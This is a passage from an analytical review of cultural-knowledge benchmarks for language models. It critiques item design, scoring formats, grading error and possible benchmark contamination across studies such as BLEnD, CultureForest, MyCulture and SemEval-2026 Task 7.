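The top three models named the right province more than 96% of the time, so the added step filters out very little. Almost all the difficulty is in the second step, which is the original IndoCulture question. SeaLLM 7B and Merak 7B, two small models trained on Indonesian text, scored about 53% on IndoCulture and only about two points lower on the two-step version.

The added step doesn't stop a model from answering by association either. *Koffo* and *lantung* cloth come from other parts of Indonesia, so a model that has identified the region as North Sumatra can choose *ulos*, the region's best-known cloth, without knowing what people there give a daughter-in-law. This is a shortcut, so the title *No Shortcuts to Culture* is overstated.

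Items with a wrong option from the right province are more informative. One asks about a casual meal out in Aceh. All three top models chose *kuah beulangong*, an elaborate ceremonial curry, over *sate matang*, an everyday grilled meat. Both dishes are Acehnese, so knowing the province isn't enough to answer the question, and the models may have picked the dish that more people write about. In another item, the models recognised Papua from a clue about cooking with hot stones, but answered that people there share pigs with relatives and neighbours. According to the answer key, people there sell the pigs by the kilogram at the market.

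Beating the graduates doesn't mean the models know each province better than its residents do. The graduates averaged 84% on Bali, West Java and Central Java, compared with 86% for the top models. On provinces far from the political and economic centre, such as Papua and Aceh, the graduates averaged 65% and the top models 77%.

Some of the remaining errors may come from flaws in the test. Annotators found significant problems in 26% of a sample of 3,000 generated questions. Permadi and colleagues then filtered the full set using three models as judges, but human annotators rejected about 22% of the questions that passed. Later checks corrected some of these. Claude wrote the questions and was also one of the judges, which might have raised its score, but GPT-5 had neither role and scored almost the same.

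### Three norms at once

Each of the 5,378 questions in *CultureForest* (2026) requires a model to consider three norms together. The questions cover 53 countries and regions, and the norms come from the Cultural Atlas, an online guide to customs. In one question, a young Afghan man greets his female cousin at a family party in Kabul. He should not offer his left hand, touch her after a handshake, or wink. Each wrong option breaks one of these norms. In the right option, he keeps his distance, puts his right hand on his chest, and smiles.

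Each question comes at three levels. On Easy, the model chooses one of four options. On Medium, it judges each option separately and must get all four right, as in CulturalBench's Hard version. On Hard, it writes its own answer, and a small model trained for the purpose checks that answer against each norm. Scores at this level run from −100 to 100, so a score of 50 does not mean that half the answers were right.

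| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 50.6% | 57.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 53.3% | 51.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.6% | 52.2% | 56.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94.0% | 25.0% | 50.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 80.4% | 0.5% | 28.0 |

By the formulas used for CulturalBench, a model with GPT-5.2's Easy score could reach at most about 71% on Medium, so strict scoring explains a little over half of GPT-5.2's 39-point drop. Phi scored 0.5%, far below the 6.25% expected from coin flips, probably because it often gave the same verdict on all four options, which always earns zero.

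Unclear items may explain some of the rest. In one of the wrong Afghan options, the man shakes his cousin's hand and briefly touches her shoulder. But the norm this supposedly breaks also allows friendly touching among family at home, where the party takes place, so a model that accepts this option hasn't obviously misunderstood Afghan manners. The problem disappears on Easy, because the model only has to see that a hand on the chest is the safest choice. Choosing the most reserved option may work for many countries, and a run with the country removed would show how well a model can score with that strategy alone.

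The Hard score partly measures thoroughness, because an answer loses points for leaving a strict norm unaddressed. GPT-5.2's answers followed strict norms 66% of the time, left them unaddressed 33% of the time, and broke them only about 0.5% of the time. An answer that recommends a hand on the chest but doesn't mention winking loses points even though its advice is good.

*CultureForest* also tests knowledge separately by requiring a model to accept a norm and reject its negation. Models did better on Medium questions when they knew most of the norms involved. But knowing more norms did not guarantee higher accuracy, since GPT-5.2 had the highest Medium accuracy of the top models and knew the smallest share of norms. The analysis also counts knowing two of the three norms as knowing "most" of them. Not knowing the third can be enough to fail, so some apparent failures to use knowledge may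 be gaps in knowledge.

In a cleaner comparison, the researchers put all three norms in the prompt. Scores rose consistently, but among the larger models the gains stopped growing with size. This is fair evidence that missing knowledge isn't the only problem, although ambiguous options like the touch on the shoulder would also produce this result.

### Wrong options based on misunderstandings

Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?*, tried to make wrong options tempting. Their benchmark, SAGE, has 4,530 items in Chinese and Spanish about 210 core concepts, such as the Chinese *yuan*, which differs from the Spanish *destino* (destiny). The prompt describes a scene that involves the concept, such as a wedding or a discussion after a film, but doesn't name the concept. In 83% of the objective questions, the wrong options draw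 on six kinds of cultural misunderstanding. For example, a character might assume that a symbol means the same everywhere or equate it with something from their own culture. The model has to identify the relevant concept and recognise the misunderstanding.

A model may easily avoid some of these traps without cultural knowledge. For example, it can reject the template "Is this one of those outdated beliefs in your culture?" as rude without knowing anything about the belief.

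GPT-4o (a 2024 model) had the best average score without help, 0.41 in Chinese. A one-sentence definition of the concept raised its score to 0.85, and a detailed explanation raised it to 0.91. The corresponding scores in Spanish were 0.40, 0.75 and 0.81. At the low end, a small LLaMA model averaged 0.04 in Chinese. Random answers to the true/false questions alone would earn about 0.10 on the whole benchmark, so this model must often have failed to give a usable answer, which Guo and colleagues counted as wrong.

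They conclude that models often have the knowledge but fail to retrieve and apply it. The experiment doesn't show this, because the definition may have supplied a fact that the model lacked. The detailed explanation even describes the cultural difference at issue in the scene, which nearly gives away the answer. A better conclusion is that GPT-4o could do most of the reasoning once it had the facts.

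### Inferring the country without using it

To show that a model has knowledge it isn't using, researchers have to improve its answers without giving it any new facts. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, did this with units of measurement. In their dataset, CAPRI, a user hints at their country, for instance by mentioning the French shop Fnac or giving a phone number in the French format. The user then asks about a picture, such as what temperature a thermometer shows. A French user should get an answer in Celsius and an American one in Fahrenheit. Miao and colleagues scored only the unit, and separately asked the model which country the user was from.

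The main experiment used 3,672 conversations and ten countries to test models including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and several from the Qwen and Gemma families. With one hint, the share of correctly named countries rose from near zero to about 80%, and with two it was almost perfect. The share of correct units started at 30% to 60% and rose much more slowly, even though the prompt asked for an answer suited to the user's background. But when Miao and colleagues told the models to infer the user's background before answering, the best ones chose the right unit about as often as they named the right country. That instruction contains no facts about France or Celsius, so the models must already have known them. Smaller models still named the right country clearly more often than they chose the right unit.

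The hints were clear to people. Annotators who had lived in the relevant country chose the expected unit in 91.2% of conversations, and in 75.0% of the American control conversations.

The two scores have very different baselines, so the size of the gap between them means less than it seems to. Always naming the same country would be right 10% of the time, while always answering in metric units and dollars would be right about 74% of the time, because most of the ten countries use metric units. Without hints, the models scored below that second baseline, so something other than the user, perhaps the picture, must often have influenced the unit. The improvement after the instruction is therefore stronger evidence than the gap. However, that improvement is limited to a few very well-known facts, and a model that links France with Celsius may still know nothing about what French preschoolers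 eat as snacks.

### Weak reasoning or missing knowledge?

A person can know all three Afghan norms and still lose track of one in a long scene. *CultureForest* also adds "irrelevant distracting information that raises cognitive load". If scores fall on items like these, the cause may be weak reasoning, so it would be a mistake to report the fall as missing cultural knowledge.

Two extra runs help to separate the causes. One asks for the relevant fact on its own, and the other repeats the item with the fact supplied. For an item that a model originally got wrong, the results suggest different explanations:

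| Fact asked on its own | Item with the fact supplied | Likely reason for the original error |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model did not retrieve or use the fact |
| Right | Wrong | Weak reasoning, or an unclear item |
| Wrong | Right | Missing knowledge |
| Wrong | Wrong | Several causes, or a faulty item |

None of the five designs fills in this whole table item by item, but most of them score at least some steps separately.

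| Design | Are the steps scored separately? | Is there a run with the facts supplied? |
|---|---|---|
| NormAd audit | Yes, applicability and conformity | Yes, the rule |
| ID-MoCQA | Yes, the province and the final answer | No |
| *CultureForest* | Partly, with a separate check of the norms | Yes, the norms |
| SAGE | No | Yes, a definition or explanation |
| CAPRI | Yes, the country and the unit | No, only an instruction to infer the background first |

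The objection is weakest against the NormAd audit. Both leading models had a conformity J of about 0.96 when they saw the rule, so the reasoning was easy for them. GPT-5.6 Luna dropped to 0.57 when it saw only the country, probably because it lacked the knowledge or didn't use it.

Reasoning load also explains few of the errors on ID-MoCQA, where the top models almost always completed the first step. Telling them to think step by step raised GPT-5's score by less than three points and the other two models' scores by two or less. Their errors probably come mostly from missing local knowledge or faulty items, though testing the models with the facts supplied would make this more certain.

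*CultureForest* is harder to interpret. Models still made errors when given the norms, which suggests weak reasoning. But ambiguous items are at least as plausible an explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4's Medium score fell from 52.8% to 49.3% with extended reasoning.

Runs with supplied facts are also limited because a model may follow any norm the prompt states, even a false one. A useful control would use items of the same length and structure about an invented country, with its three norms stated in the prompt. No model could know these norms in advance, so errors would show how much difficulty comes from the reasoning and wording alone.

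## Asking for the answer without options

Without the four options, the model has to come up with "jelly" itself when asked about preschool snacks in West Java. It can no longer eliminate toast, look for an option worded differently from the rest, or guess correctly one time in four. But it can still name whatever it associates most strongly with West Java, or repeat an answer it saw in training. Comparing scores with and without options is therefore a good way to test for reliance on elimination and option cues, but a weak way to test for reliance on country association.

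### Two formats, one ranking

The best evidence in favour of multiple choice is that BLEnD's short-answer and multiple-choice scores correlate closely. Myung and colleagues correlated the two sets of scores across the 16 countries and regions for each model separately, and the average correlation was 0.93. The correlation rises to 0.98 when scores are first averaged over models, which removes much of the random variation. Someone who only wants to know whether models do better on Spain than on Ethiopia can therefore use multiple choice.

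However, a correlation does not depend on the level of either score. In the earlier formula for correcting a score, accuracy is K + (1 − K)s, where K is the share of answers a model knows and s is how often a shortcut works on the rest. If s is the same for every country, accuracy is a linear function of K, so it correlates perfectly with knowledge whether the shortcut is weak or strong.

| Share of answers known | Score with blind guessing (s = 25%) | Score with a strong shortcut (s = 75%) |
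|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85% | 95% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| 20% | 40% | 80% |

The countries rank in the same order in all three columns, but in the last column a model scores 80% on a country where its knowledge covers one answer in five.

Scores on BLEnD also vary widely between countries. When asked in the local languages, the models averaged 79% on short-answer questions about the United States and 12% on those about Ethiopia. With such a wide range, even two crude measures would mostly rank the countries in the same order.

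### GPT-4.1 on the same regions

The agreement is weaker in *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, which collected BLEnD-style data for new regions. Its organisers tested GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, in both formats. These are some of its scores on questions in English:

| Region | Short answers | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | 43.4% | 84.9% | 79.9% |
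| Japan | 54.0% | 89.0% | 85.4% |
| Bulgaria | 57.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Ireland | 60.0% | 91.1% | 88.2% |
| Australia | 72.0% | 90.3% | 87.0% |

Across 11 of the new regions, short-answer and multiple-choice scores have a correlation of only about 0.47, which drops to 0.15 without Morocco. Australia has the best short-answer score of the 11 but comes eighth in multiple choice. The correlation is lowered by the use of only one model, by multiple-choice scores close to the maximum, and by smaller differences between regions than in BLEnD. Still, the result suggests that BLEnD's correlation of 0.93 holds for large differences between countries but not for small ones.

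The gap in level is between 31 and 41 points for Morocco, Japan and Ireland, and blind guessing accounts for no more than five of them. If GPT-4.1 knew only the answers it could produce, it must have picked the right option on roughly three quarters of the items it did not know. That would be a remarkably good shortcut. But the two tests differ in other ways too:

- **Which questions remain.** BLEnD's multiple-choice part leaves out questions without a typical answer, and the SemEval annotators flagged items with more than one correct option for removal. The short-answer scores are all multiples of 0.2, which fits a test of all 500 questions. Some of these may have no good answer in a given region, such as a question about the Mid-Autumn Festival in Bulgaria.
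- **How many answers count.** A short answer is right if it matches any accepted answer, while a multiple-choice item has a single key. For Mexican street food, "tamales" would pass as a short answer although "tacos" got more votes. This difference favours short answers, so it makes the gap look smaller than it would otherwise be.
- **How the scoring works.** A program compares each short answer with the accepted ones and requires an exact match, after reducing words to a basic form. A correct answer in unexpected wording counts as wrong.

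Recognising an answer is also easier than recalling it, for models as for people. When asked directly in the tests with Wikipedia facts, GPT-5 failed to produce about one in six of the facts it had stored. Some of the gap between multiple-choice and short-answer scores therefore reflects real but partial knowledge. A high multiple-choice score can overstate what a model knows, but a low short-answer score can also understate it.

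### How much of the gap is grading error?

One team in the SemEval competition had its Persian answers regraded by people, who scored the system 18 percentage points higher than the automatic scorer had. Exact matching is hard in Persian because, for example, the everyday form of the word for bread is spelled differently from the standard one, and writers use several sets of numerals. English has fewer such variants, so the error there is probably smaller. Even if it were just as large, adding 18 points to GPT-4.1's short-answer scores would leave them 10 to 19 points below its corrected multiple-choice scores for Morocco, Japan and Ireland, so grading error could explain half the gap or more, but not all of it.

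Translation may add to the error in English. GPT-4.1 scored 66.4% on questions about Japan in Japanese and 54.0% in English. Its recall of Japanese customs may be better in Japanese, but its English answers also had to match a translation of what the annotators wrote.

A more forgiving scorer can fail in the opposite direction. Iranmanesh, Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *TARAZ*, scored 15 models' answers to BLEnD's Persian questions in several ways. Besides exact matching, they used GPT-5 as a judge and a similarity measure that compares embeddings of the model's answer and the accepted ones. (The similarity scores below also include some clean-up of Persian spelling and numerals.)

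| Model | Exact match | GPT-5 as judge | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 79.4% | 81.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5 | 73.2% | 71.9% | 85.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 53.3% | 31.1% | 74.8% |
| Phi-4 | 25.0% | 23.5% | 73.2% |

Depending on the scorer, Claude's lead over GPT-5 ranges from zero to almost ten points, and Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, is marked correct on either a quarter or nearly three quarters of the questions.

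Iranmanesh and colleagues prefer the similarity measure because it agreed with the majority of three human graders on 95.1% of answers, compared with 82.4% for the GPT-5 judge. But they checked only 70 answers, all by GPT-5, and more than 85% of the graders' verdicts were "correct", so a scorer that accepted every answer would also have done well. To test whether the measure rejects wrong answers, they would have needed human-graded answers from a weak model such as Phi-4, whose score of 73% looks much too high.

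Another reason for caution about these figures is that the similarity score is exactly 5 points above the judge's score for all 15 models on a second Persian dataset in the same work, and for 14 of the 15 on a third. Separately computed measures should not differ by the same amount so consistently.

The SemEval organisers chose exact matching because similar answers can be culturally different. If the correct answer to a question about breakfast is a croissant, "cake" or "bread" is close in meaning but wrong. Human graders can make this distinction, but they don't always agree. The three Persian graders agreed with one another on 80% to 86% of the answers, so a difference of a few points between two models may depend on who graded the answers.

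### MyCulture's closed and open versions

A fairer comparison uses the same questions in both formats. For *MyCulture*, Hew, Low and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,326 Malay-language questions about Malaysia, each in a closed and an "open-ended" version, and tested 14 models.

| Model | Closed | Open | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.9% | 38.4% | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.9% | 37.2% | 26 |
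| MaLLaM Tiny (Malaysian) | 61.4% | 18.7% | 43 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 36.7% | 19.4% | 17 |

Hew and colleagues conclude that closed questions create an illusion of competence. However, their open version still shows the model all the candidate statements, so it doesn't test free recall. One item lists four statements about Malaysian food, including one that satay comes from Thailand. In the closed version, the model chooses among four combinations of statements ("I and III", "II and IV" and so on). In the open version, it has to give the exact set of correct statements itself. Other items ask it to put events in order or match two lists.

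A model can answer the closed versions with only partial knowledge. One question asks the model to match four traditional costumes to Malaysian states. The Iban, an indigenous people, live mainly in Sarawak, and only one of the four options pairs their costume with that state. A model that knows this one fact can choose the right option, while the open version requires all four pairs. The model still uses cultural knowledge, but it gets full credit for knowing a quarter of the facts.

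Strict scoring then exaggerates the fall, as it did when CulturalBench turned each option into a true-or-false question. A model that judges each of four statements correctly with probability 0.79 gets all four right only 39% of the time (0.79⁴) if its errors are independent, which is about the same as GPT-4o's open score.

A random guess is less likely to be right in the open version, though Hew and colleagues overstate the difference for matching questions. Four statements can form 15 non-empty sets, so a random guess at the correct set is right 6.7% of the time. For matching four items with four others, Hew and colleagues put the chance at about 0.17%, but if each item has one partner, there are only 24 ways to pair them and the chance is 4.2%.

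Open scores also partly reflect how well a model handles the output format, not only what it knows about Malaysia. When Hew and colleagues made MaLLaM Tiny fill in a fixed form instead of writing freely, its open score rose from 18.7% to 38.2%. The same change lowered DeepSeek-V3's score from 37.2% to 2.9% because the model did not follow the form.

### Choosing and explaining in the Igbo study

*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* reports the largest gap between formats. It has 296 questions about Igbo customs, each with and without options. One question is how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into five parts. In the version without options, the model has to explain its answer in two to four sentences.

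Each wrong option represents a particular kind of misunderstanding:

| Type of distractor | What it does | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Western default | Reads Igbo customs through Western assumptions, such as individualism | 292 |
| Shallow description | Recognises the surface of a custom but misses its meaning | 256 |
| Ethnolinguistic substitution | Replaces the Igbo custom with a Yoruba or Hausa one | 174 |
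| Pan-African generalisation | Offers a broad stereotype about Africa | 166 |

An Igbo linguist graded eight models' English and Igbo answers to 59 of the questions. GPT-4o mini (a 2024 model) chose the right option 87.0% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, with 97.2% and 26.0%. No other model gave a fully correct explanation more than 4.5% of the time. The study concludes that multiple-choice formats reward "pattern matching, not genuine cultural reasoning".

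The multiple-choice scores look inflated. When the questions were in English, two small Llama models (8 billion parameters each) chose the right option more than 96% of the time. It is hard to believe that they know Igbo burial rites and proverbs that well. The distractors are probably too easy to reject. One proverb is about sharing resources first within the extended family and then within the nuclear family, and its "Western default" option calls for strictly equal individual portions "to promote absolute egalitarianism". A reader who knows no Igbo can still reject that as the meaning of a traditional proverb. Testing the models on the options alone, without the questions, would show how often they can pick the right answer this way, but the study did not include such a test.

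The 2.3% is much weaker evidence, because explaining a custom takes more than knowing the answer. A model might give the right meaning of the five-part kola nut but invent a detail of the ritual. It would know what the multiple-choice item tests, but its explanation would not be fully accurate.

The grading scale had a middle score for such cases: 2 for completely accurate and specific, 1 for partly accurate or superficial, and 0 for completely wrong, invented or blank. The published averages imply that the linguist gave GPT-4o mini's 177 answers four twos, three ones and 170 zeros, and Gemini's 46 twos, two ones and 129 zeros. The middle score was therefore rare. Partly right answers should be common when models write several sentences about customs they have only partly learned, so many of the answers scored zero probably contained something correct.

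The instructions also favored low scores, since they told the grader to choose the lower score when in doubt. Only one linguist graded the answers, so we can't tell how another Igbo speaker would have scored them. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the other seven models' answers an average accuracy score of 0.57, while the linguist gave them 0.05. The study treats this gap as proof that the automatic judge is too lenient. It probably is, but a strict human grader would produce the same gap. The study also didn't include explanations written by Igbo people and graded blind on the same scale, so we don't know what score a knowledgeable person would get.

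The study gives good reason to distrust the high multiple-choice scores, but the gap between 87.0% and 2.3% does not measure how much pattern matching contributed. A better test would ask for a short answer and check whether it contains the fact stated in the correct option. If GPT-4o mini named the right meaning of the kola nut half the time, its failures in those cases would be failures to explain the meaning.

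A model that fails to name a fact may lack it or may not recall it at the right moment. To separate these causes, Nobakhtian, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar combined direct knowledge questions with multiple-choice and open tasks in which 11 models had to recognise a literary allusion (*Evaluating Cultural Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs Through Persian Allusions*). The models had strong basic knowledge, so when one misses an allusion in a poem, a missing fact is often not the most likely explanation. The Igbo study has no separate knowledge questions.

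### Free recall in 2026

The best source for a current measure of recall is *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, July 2026), which tests short factual answers. It put 1,064 questions to 21 models in 11 languages, five times each. Native speakers wrote the questions from local-language sources such as encyclopedias, official websites and regional forums. Each question has one checkable answer and is asked without options.

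| Model | Right | Wrong | No clear answer | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 29.6% | 2.6% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1% | 43.2% | 1.7% | 56.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50.4% | 48.0% | 1.6% | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5% | 21.7% | 38.8% | 64.5% |

The best model got about two thirds of the questions right, far below the 90%-plus scores now common on multiple-choice tests of everyday culture. The table also separates declined questions from wrong answers, which a forced-choice test can't do. Claude Opus 4.7 got fewer questions right than GPT-5.5 but gave half as many wrong answers, because it declined so often.

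Chen and colleagues describe three mechanisms that keep users from noticing such gaps:

- **Overconfidence.** When models reported more than 90% confidence in an answer, most were right only 20% to 50% of the time.
- **Stochastic competence.** A model asked the same question repeatedly sometimes gives the right answer and sometimes doesn't, so one lucky answer can look like knowledge.
- **Unequal retrieval.** Web search added four to five points for GPT-5.2 and Doubao-2.0-lite but nothing for DeepSeek-V3.2.

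The first is a serious practical problem, because a user can't tell from a model's confidence which answers to check. The evidence for the second partly reflects the number of answers sampled. Chen and colleagues compare the best and the worst of up to 32 answers to a question. A model with a 10% chance of being right each time has a 97% chance of at least one right answer in 32 tries, so we should expect a wide gap between best and worst when a model's knowledge is uncertain. A more informative measure would be how often a model's most frequent answer is right.

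Gemini's 67.9% does not measure how much of everyday culture it knows, because many questions are about history, institutions and literature, and the test is hard by design. While building it, Chen and colleagues tried the questions on GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao, and reviewers could then revise or replace those that the models usually answered correctly. This filtering lowers scores in general, and it may lower them more for later models from the same three companies. Gemini was not used in the filtering, so some of its 13-point lead over GPT-5.5 may come from the way the test was made. Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged all the answers, including its own, but it only had to check whether each one contained the reference answer, which leaves little room for bias.

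MSQA therefore differs from the multiple-choice benchmarks in content as well as format, so we can't use the gap between 68% and 90% to estimate how much the options help.

### Stereotypes in free answers

A model can still answer by country association when the options are removed. All four terms of the earlier sum still apply when the model chooses among every answer it could write. Association may even matter more, because the model can always answer with a country's most famous dish, which a multiple-choice item may not list.

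Myung and colleagues found this pattern when they had people classify GPT-4's wrong short answers, apparently 120 for each country. For Ethiopia, 48% of the wrong answers were stereotypical. West Java and Assam also had many stereotypical answers, and most were about food or festivals. GPT-4 kept answering "seblak" to questions about food in West Java. Its answers seem to have depended only on the topic and the region, and not on details such as whether the eater was a toddler or a wedding guest.

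Other wrong answers reflected a neighbouring country. Most of GPT-4's wrong answers about North Korea took a South Korean point of view, and 18% used words that only South Koreans use. For Azerbaijan, it drew on other countries in the Caucasus and sometimes answered in Turkish. It also named a nonexistent "Ruslan Cfrov" as the country's most famous basketball player. Free answers show what a model substitutes for missing knowledge. A multiple-choice question would have shown only that the model chose a wrong option, or a right one if the options included no South Korean answer.

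This analysis covers only wrong answers, so it can't show how often a stereotyped answer was marked correct. BLEnD accepts a short answer if it matches any annotator's answer. A program that replied "seblak" to every food question about West Java would be marked correct whenever an annotator had named that dish.

Researchers could use BLEnD's published answers to check whether a model overuses a famous dish, without recruiting new annotators. The short-answer part of BLEnD has 105 questions about food. Researchers could count how many of these a model answers with seblak, for example, and compare that with how often the people from West Java gave the same answer. If the model named seblak far more often than they did, even its correct seblak answers would be doubtful evidence of knowledge.

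## New regions, unseen questions and training experiments

A model that answers "jelly" without being given any options may still have been trained on BLEnD's published files, which contain the answer. Open-ended questions don't prevent this contamination, so some researchers use a held-out design, which tests a model on material that cannot have been in its training data. Companies usually keep their training data secret, so the only safe material for testing their models is what people wrote after the training ended. Researchers who train a model themselves have more control because they can choose which questions to train it on and keep the rest for the test.

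### Choosing what to hold out

If a model has seen the West Java snack item with its correct answer, a researcher who wants to test it on something new can hold out at least five different things.

| Held out | Example of a test question | What memory can't supply | What still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | The same snack question with three other distractors | The exact set of options | Remembering that the answer was jelly |
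| Templates | A question about street food in West Java | The answer to this question | Country association |
| Answers | A question whose right answer was never right in the practice items | The habit of picking familiar right answers | Country association, and rejecting answers that were right elsewhere |
| Countries | The snack question about Bulgaria | What Bulgarian annotators said | Country association, and rejecting toast because it was the Greek answer |
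| The whole dataset | A new benchmark by different people | Any of its questions or answers | Country association, if the new distractors are foreign too |

Holding out items is almost useless for BLEnD, because many items share the same question and right answer. *BLEnD-Vis* keeps up to five versions of each fact. If a researcher put a random 80% of the items into training, more than 99% of test items with four other versions would have at least one of those versions in the training data.

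None of the designs in the table rules out country association, because a model learns from ordinary web text that cilok comes from West Java even if it has never seen the benchmark. Held-out designs test whether a model has memorized the benchmark, so a researcher who also wants to block association has to change the distractors.

Holding out countries has another weakness when the wrong options are other countries' answers. A model that remembers BLEnD's old answers could recognise three options as Greek, Iranian and Mexican and pick the fourth for Bulgaria without ever having seen a Bulgarian answer.

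### Old and new regions in one competition

*SemEval-2026 Task 7* comes close to a natural experiment on contamination. Myung and colleagues published BLEnD's 52,600 question-answer pairs in 2024, so any later model could have trained on them. For the competition, the organisers translated or adapted the same questions for 17 more combinations of language and region and collected new answers from local people. They barred participants from training on any of the data, but this rule did not apply to the companies whose models the participants used.

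These are some of the average scores:

| System | Multiple choice, old regions | Multiple choice, new regions | Short answers, old regions | Short answers, new regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUIR | 98.5% | 94.8% | 56.6% | 54.4% |
| Pinetree | 88.3% | 93.1% | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt | 87.9% | 92.7% | 59.7% | 59.5% |
| K-NLPers | 86.4% | 90.6% | 56.4% | 55.1% |
| king001 | – | – | 98.6% | 59.5% |

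(The short-answer averages for old regions come from the published regional scores. GPT-4.1's average covers half of the combinations of language and region.)

The short answers are the clearest case. Team king001 scored exactly the same as a simply prompted GPT-4.1 on the new regions but almost 40 points higher on the old ones, where it had perfect scores on questions about China in both Chinese and English.

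Cultural knowledge can't explain those scores. Even in Persian, where exact matching marks many good answers wrong, king001 got 99.2%, so it must have matched the annotators' wording as well as their customs. Its scores in the old regions also barely depended on the language. In 10 of the 14 old regions with questions in two languages, its English and local-language scores were identical to the first decimal. But for Morocco, a new region, it got 32.0% in Arabic and 47.8% in English.

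The organisers think it plausible that companies fine-tuned Gemini and GPT-5 on earlier versions of BLEnD, so they use only the new regions for their main results. Such scores could also come from retrieval. The king001 system looked up passages in a collection of cultural knowledge and gave them to GPT-5.2. If the collection contained BLEnD's answers, GPT-5.2 could have answered correctly without having been trained on them. The organisers don't describe the collection in enough detail to tell whether it did.

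Recalling about 15,000 answers almost perfectly from training alone would be remarkable, so it seems more likely that king001's system looked them up. But team LocuPrompt also got a perfect score for China, and the organisers' description of its system doesn't mention lookup. Whether or not they used lookup, these two teams' old short-answer scores don't measure what a model knows about everyday life.

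### Why GUIR's fall is suggestive

The multiple-choice results are harder to interpret. GUIR, which won this part of the competition, scored 3.7 points lower on the new regions than on the old ones, while Pinetree scored 4.8 points higher. *Pinetree at SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Yam and Yam, 2026) describes a simple prompting strategy with no fine-tuning or retrieval. Pinetree's gain was nearly the same as GPT-4.1's, and all nine systems that improved gained between 3 and 6 points.

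The new regions are therefore probably easier. They include France, Sweden and Australia, while the old ones include Ethiopia, Assam and North Korea. Annotators also checked the new items for a second correct option, so fewer correct answers are probably marked wrong.

This makes GUIR's drop in score more suspicious. It made 71% as many mistakes as GPT-4.1 on the new regions, but only 12% as many on the old ones. At the 71% ratio, it would have scored about 91% on the old regions instead of 98.5%. It also got every West Java item right. The West Java answer key is based on five people under 30, and another resident would presumably disagree with some of it. A perfect score therefore suggests that the system had information about the key beyond knowledge of West Java.

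A second system, uir-cis-7, shows a similar pattern in the organisers' results, with 98.2% on the old regions and an average of 94.0% on 11 of the new ones. However, *uir-cis-7 at SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports an overall accuracy of 89.02%. Scores around 98% and 94% cannot average to 89%, so the figures probably come from different runs or different ways of scoring. Relying on this system as a second case would be unwise until someone explains the difference.

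Contamination would explain GUIR's results if GPT-5-mini, the model it used, had trained on BLEnD. The team's short-answer scores are evidence against this, because they were only about two points higher on the old regions than on the new ones, and memorised answers should have helped there too. However, GUIR may have used a different model for its short answers, and a model could memorise multiple-choice items without being able to write the answers. The fall in multiple-choice scores may also come from something specific to the old items, such as their repetition.

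A more direct test for contamination would give a model BLEnD's snack question about West Java and ask it to complete the published item, including the wrong options. A model that knows about West Java might answer "jelly", but it could not infer from that knowledge that the three wrong options were toast, candy and mashed potato rice. A model that often reproduced such arbitrary sets would almost certainly have seen the items. Failure to reproduce them would be weaker evidence that it had not, since a model can learn an answer from an item without being able to recite the item.

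The organisers have also put the data for the new regions online, so a model trained after the competition may have seen those answers too. The questions have been public since 2024.

### Finding the answer by counting

A BLEnD question with five distractors has ten versions, one for each set of three. The right answer appears in all ten, and each distractor appears in six. With n distractors, the share of versions that contain a particular one is

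C(n − 1, 2) / C(n, 3) = 3/n

where C(n, 3) is the number of ways to choose three distractors from n. This share is below 1 whenever there are at least four distractors. A short program could then find the right answer by counting which option is always there, without a language model or any knowledge of the country. When several answers tied for first place, counting alone isn't enough. But the tied answers never appear together, while every pair of distractors does, so a program could still identify them.

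The multiple-choice file that *BLEnD-Vis* drew on has about 306,000 items, but 500 templates and 16 regions allow at most 8,000 combinations of question and region. Each combination is therefore repeated in at least 38 versions on average.

A system can benefit without deliberately counting options. Suppose a model answers seven of the ten versions correctly and spreads its three mistakes over different distractors. If the system replaces every answer with the one the model chose most often, its score rises from 70% to 100%. Someone who asks a chatbot a single question doesn't get this correction.

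GUIR's system had GPT-5-mini reason through each item, then applied what the organisers call "cross-locale majority voting to correct inconsistent predictions", and finally had three copies of a model debate the answers still in doubt. "Cross-locale" suggests that the vote compared answers for different regions. The organisers' description doesn't establish whether it also compared different versions of one question, so it's unclear whether GUIR used the repetition.

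Still, repetition could produce a gap between old and new regions without any contamination, because the old regions have more versions. Yam and Yam counted 5,241 errors, or 11.15% of the items, which implies a total of about 47,000. If the old part kept the 37,557 items that Myung and colleagues counted in 2024, there are about 2,350 items per old region and about 675 per new one. A vote across versions would therefore have more answers to count in the old regions.

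Two more scores would help settle the question: GPT-5-mini's accuracy before the vote, and the whole system's accuracy on one randomly chosen version of each question. If the old regions kept their advantage in both, repetition could not be the cause, and contamination would be much more likely.

### Training on text and testing on pictures

Researchers who train a model themselves can study what it learns from practice on cultural questions. The practice might teach it new facts, make existing knowledge easier to retrieve, or just familiarise it with the question format.

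*BLEnD-Vis* trained models on text questions and tested them on pictures, and also did the reverse. It split the data by template, so a model trained on questions about snacks could be tested on one about summer sports. Training on text raised picture scores by an average of 16.15 points, but training on pictures raised text scores by only 3.98.

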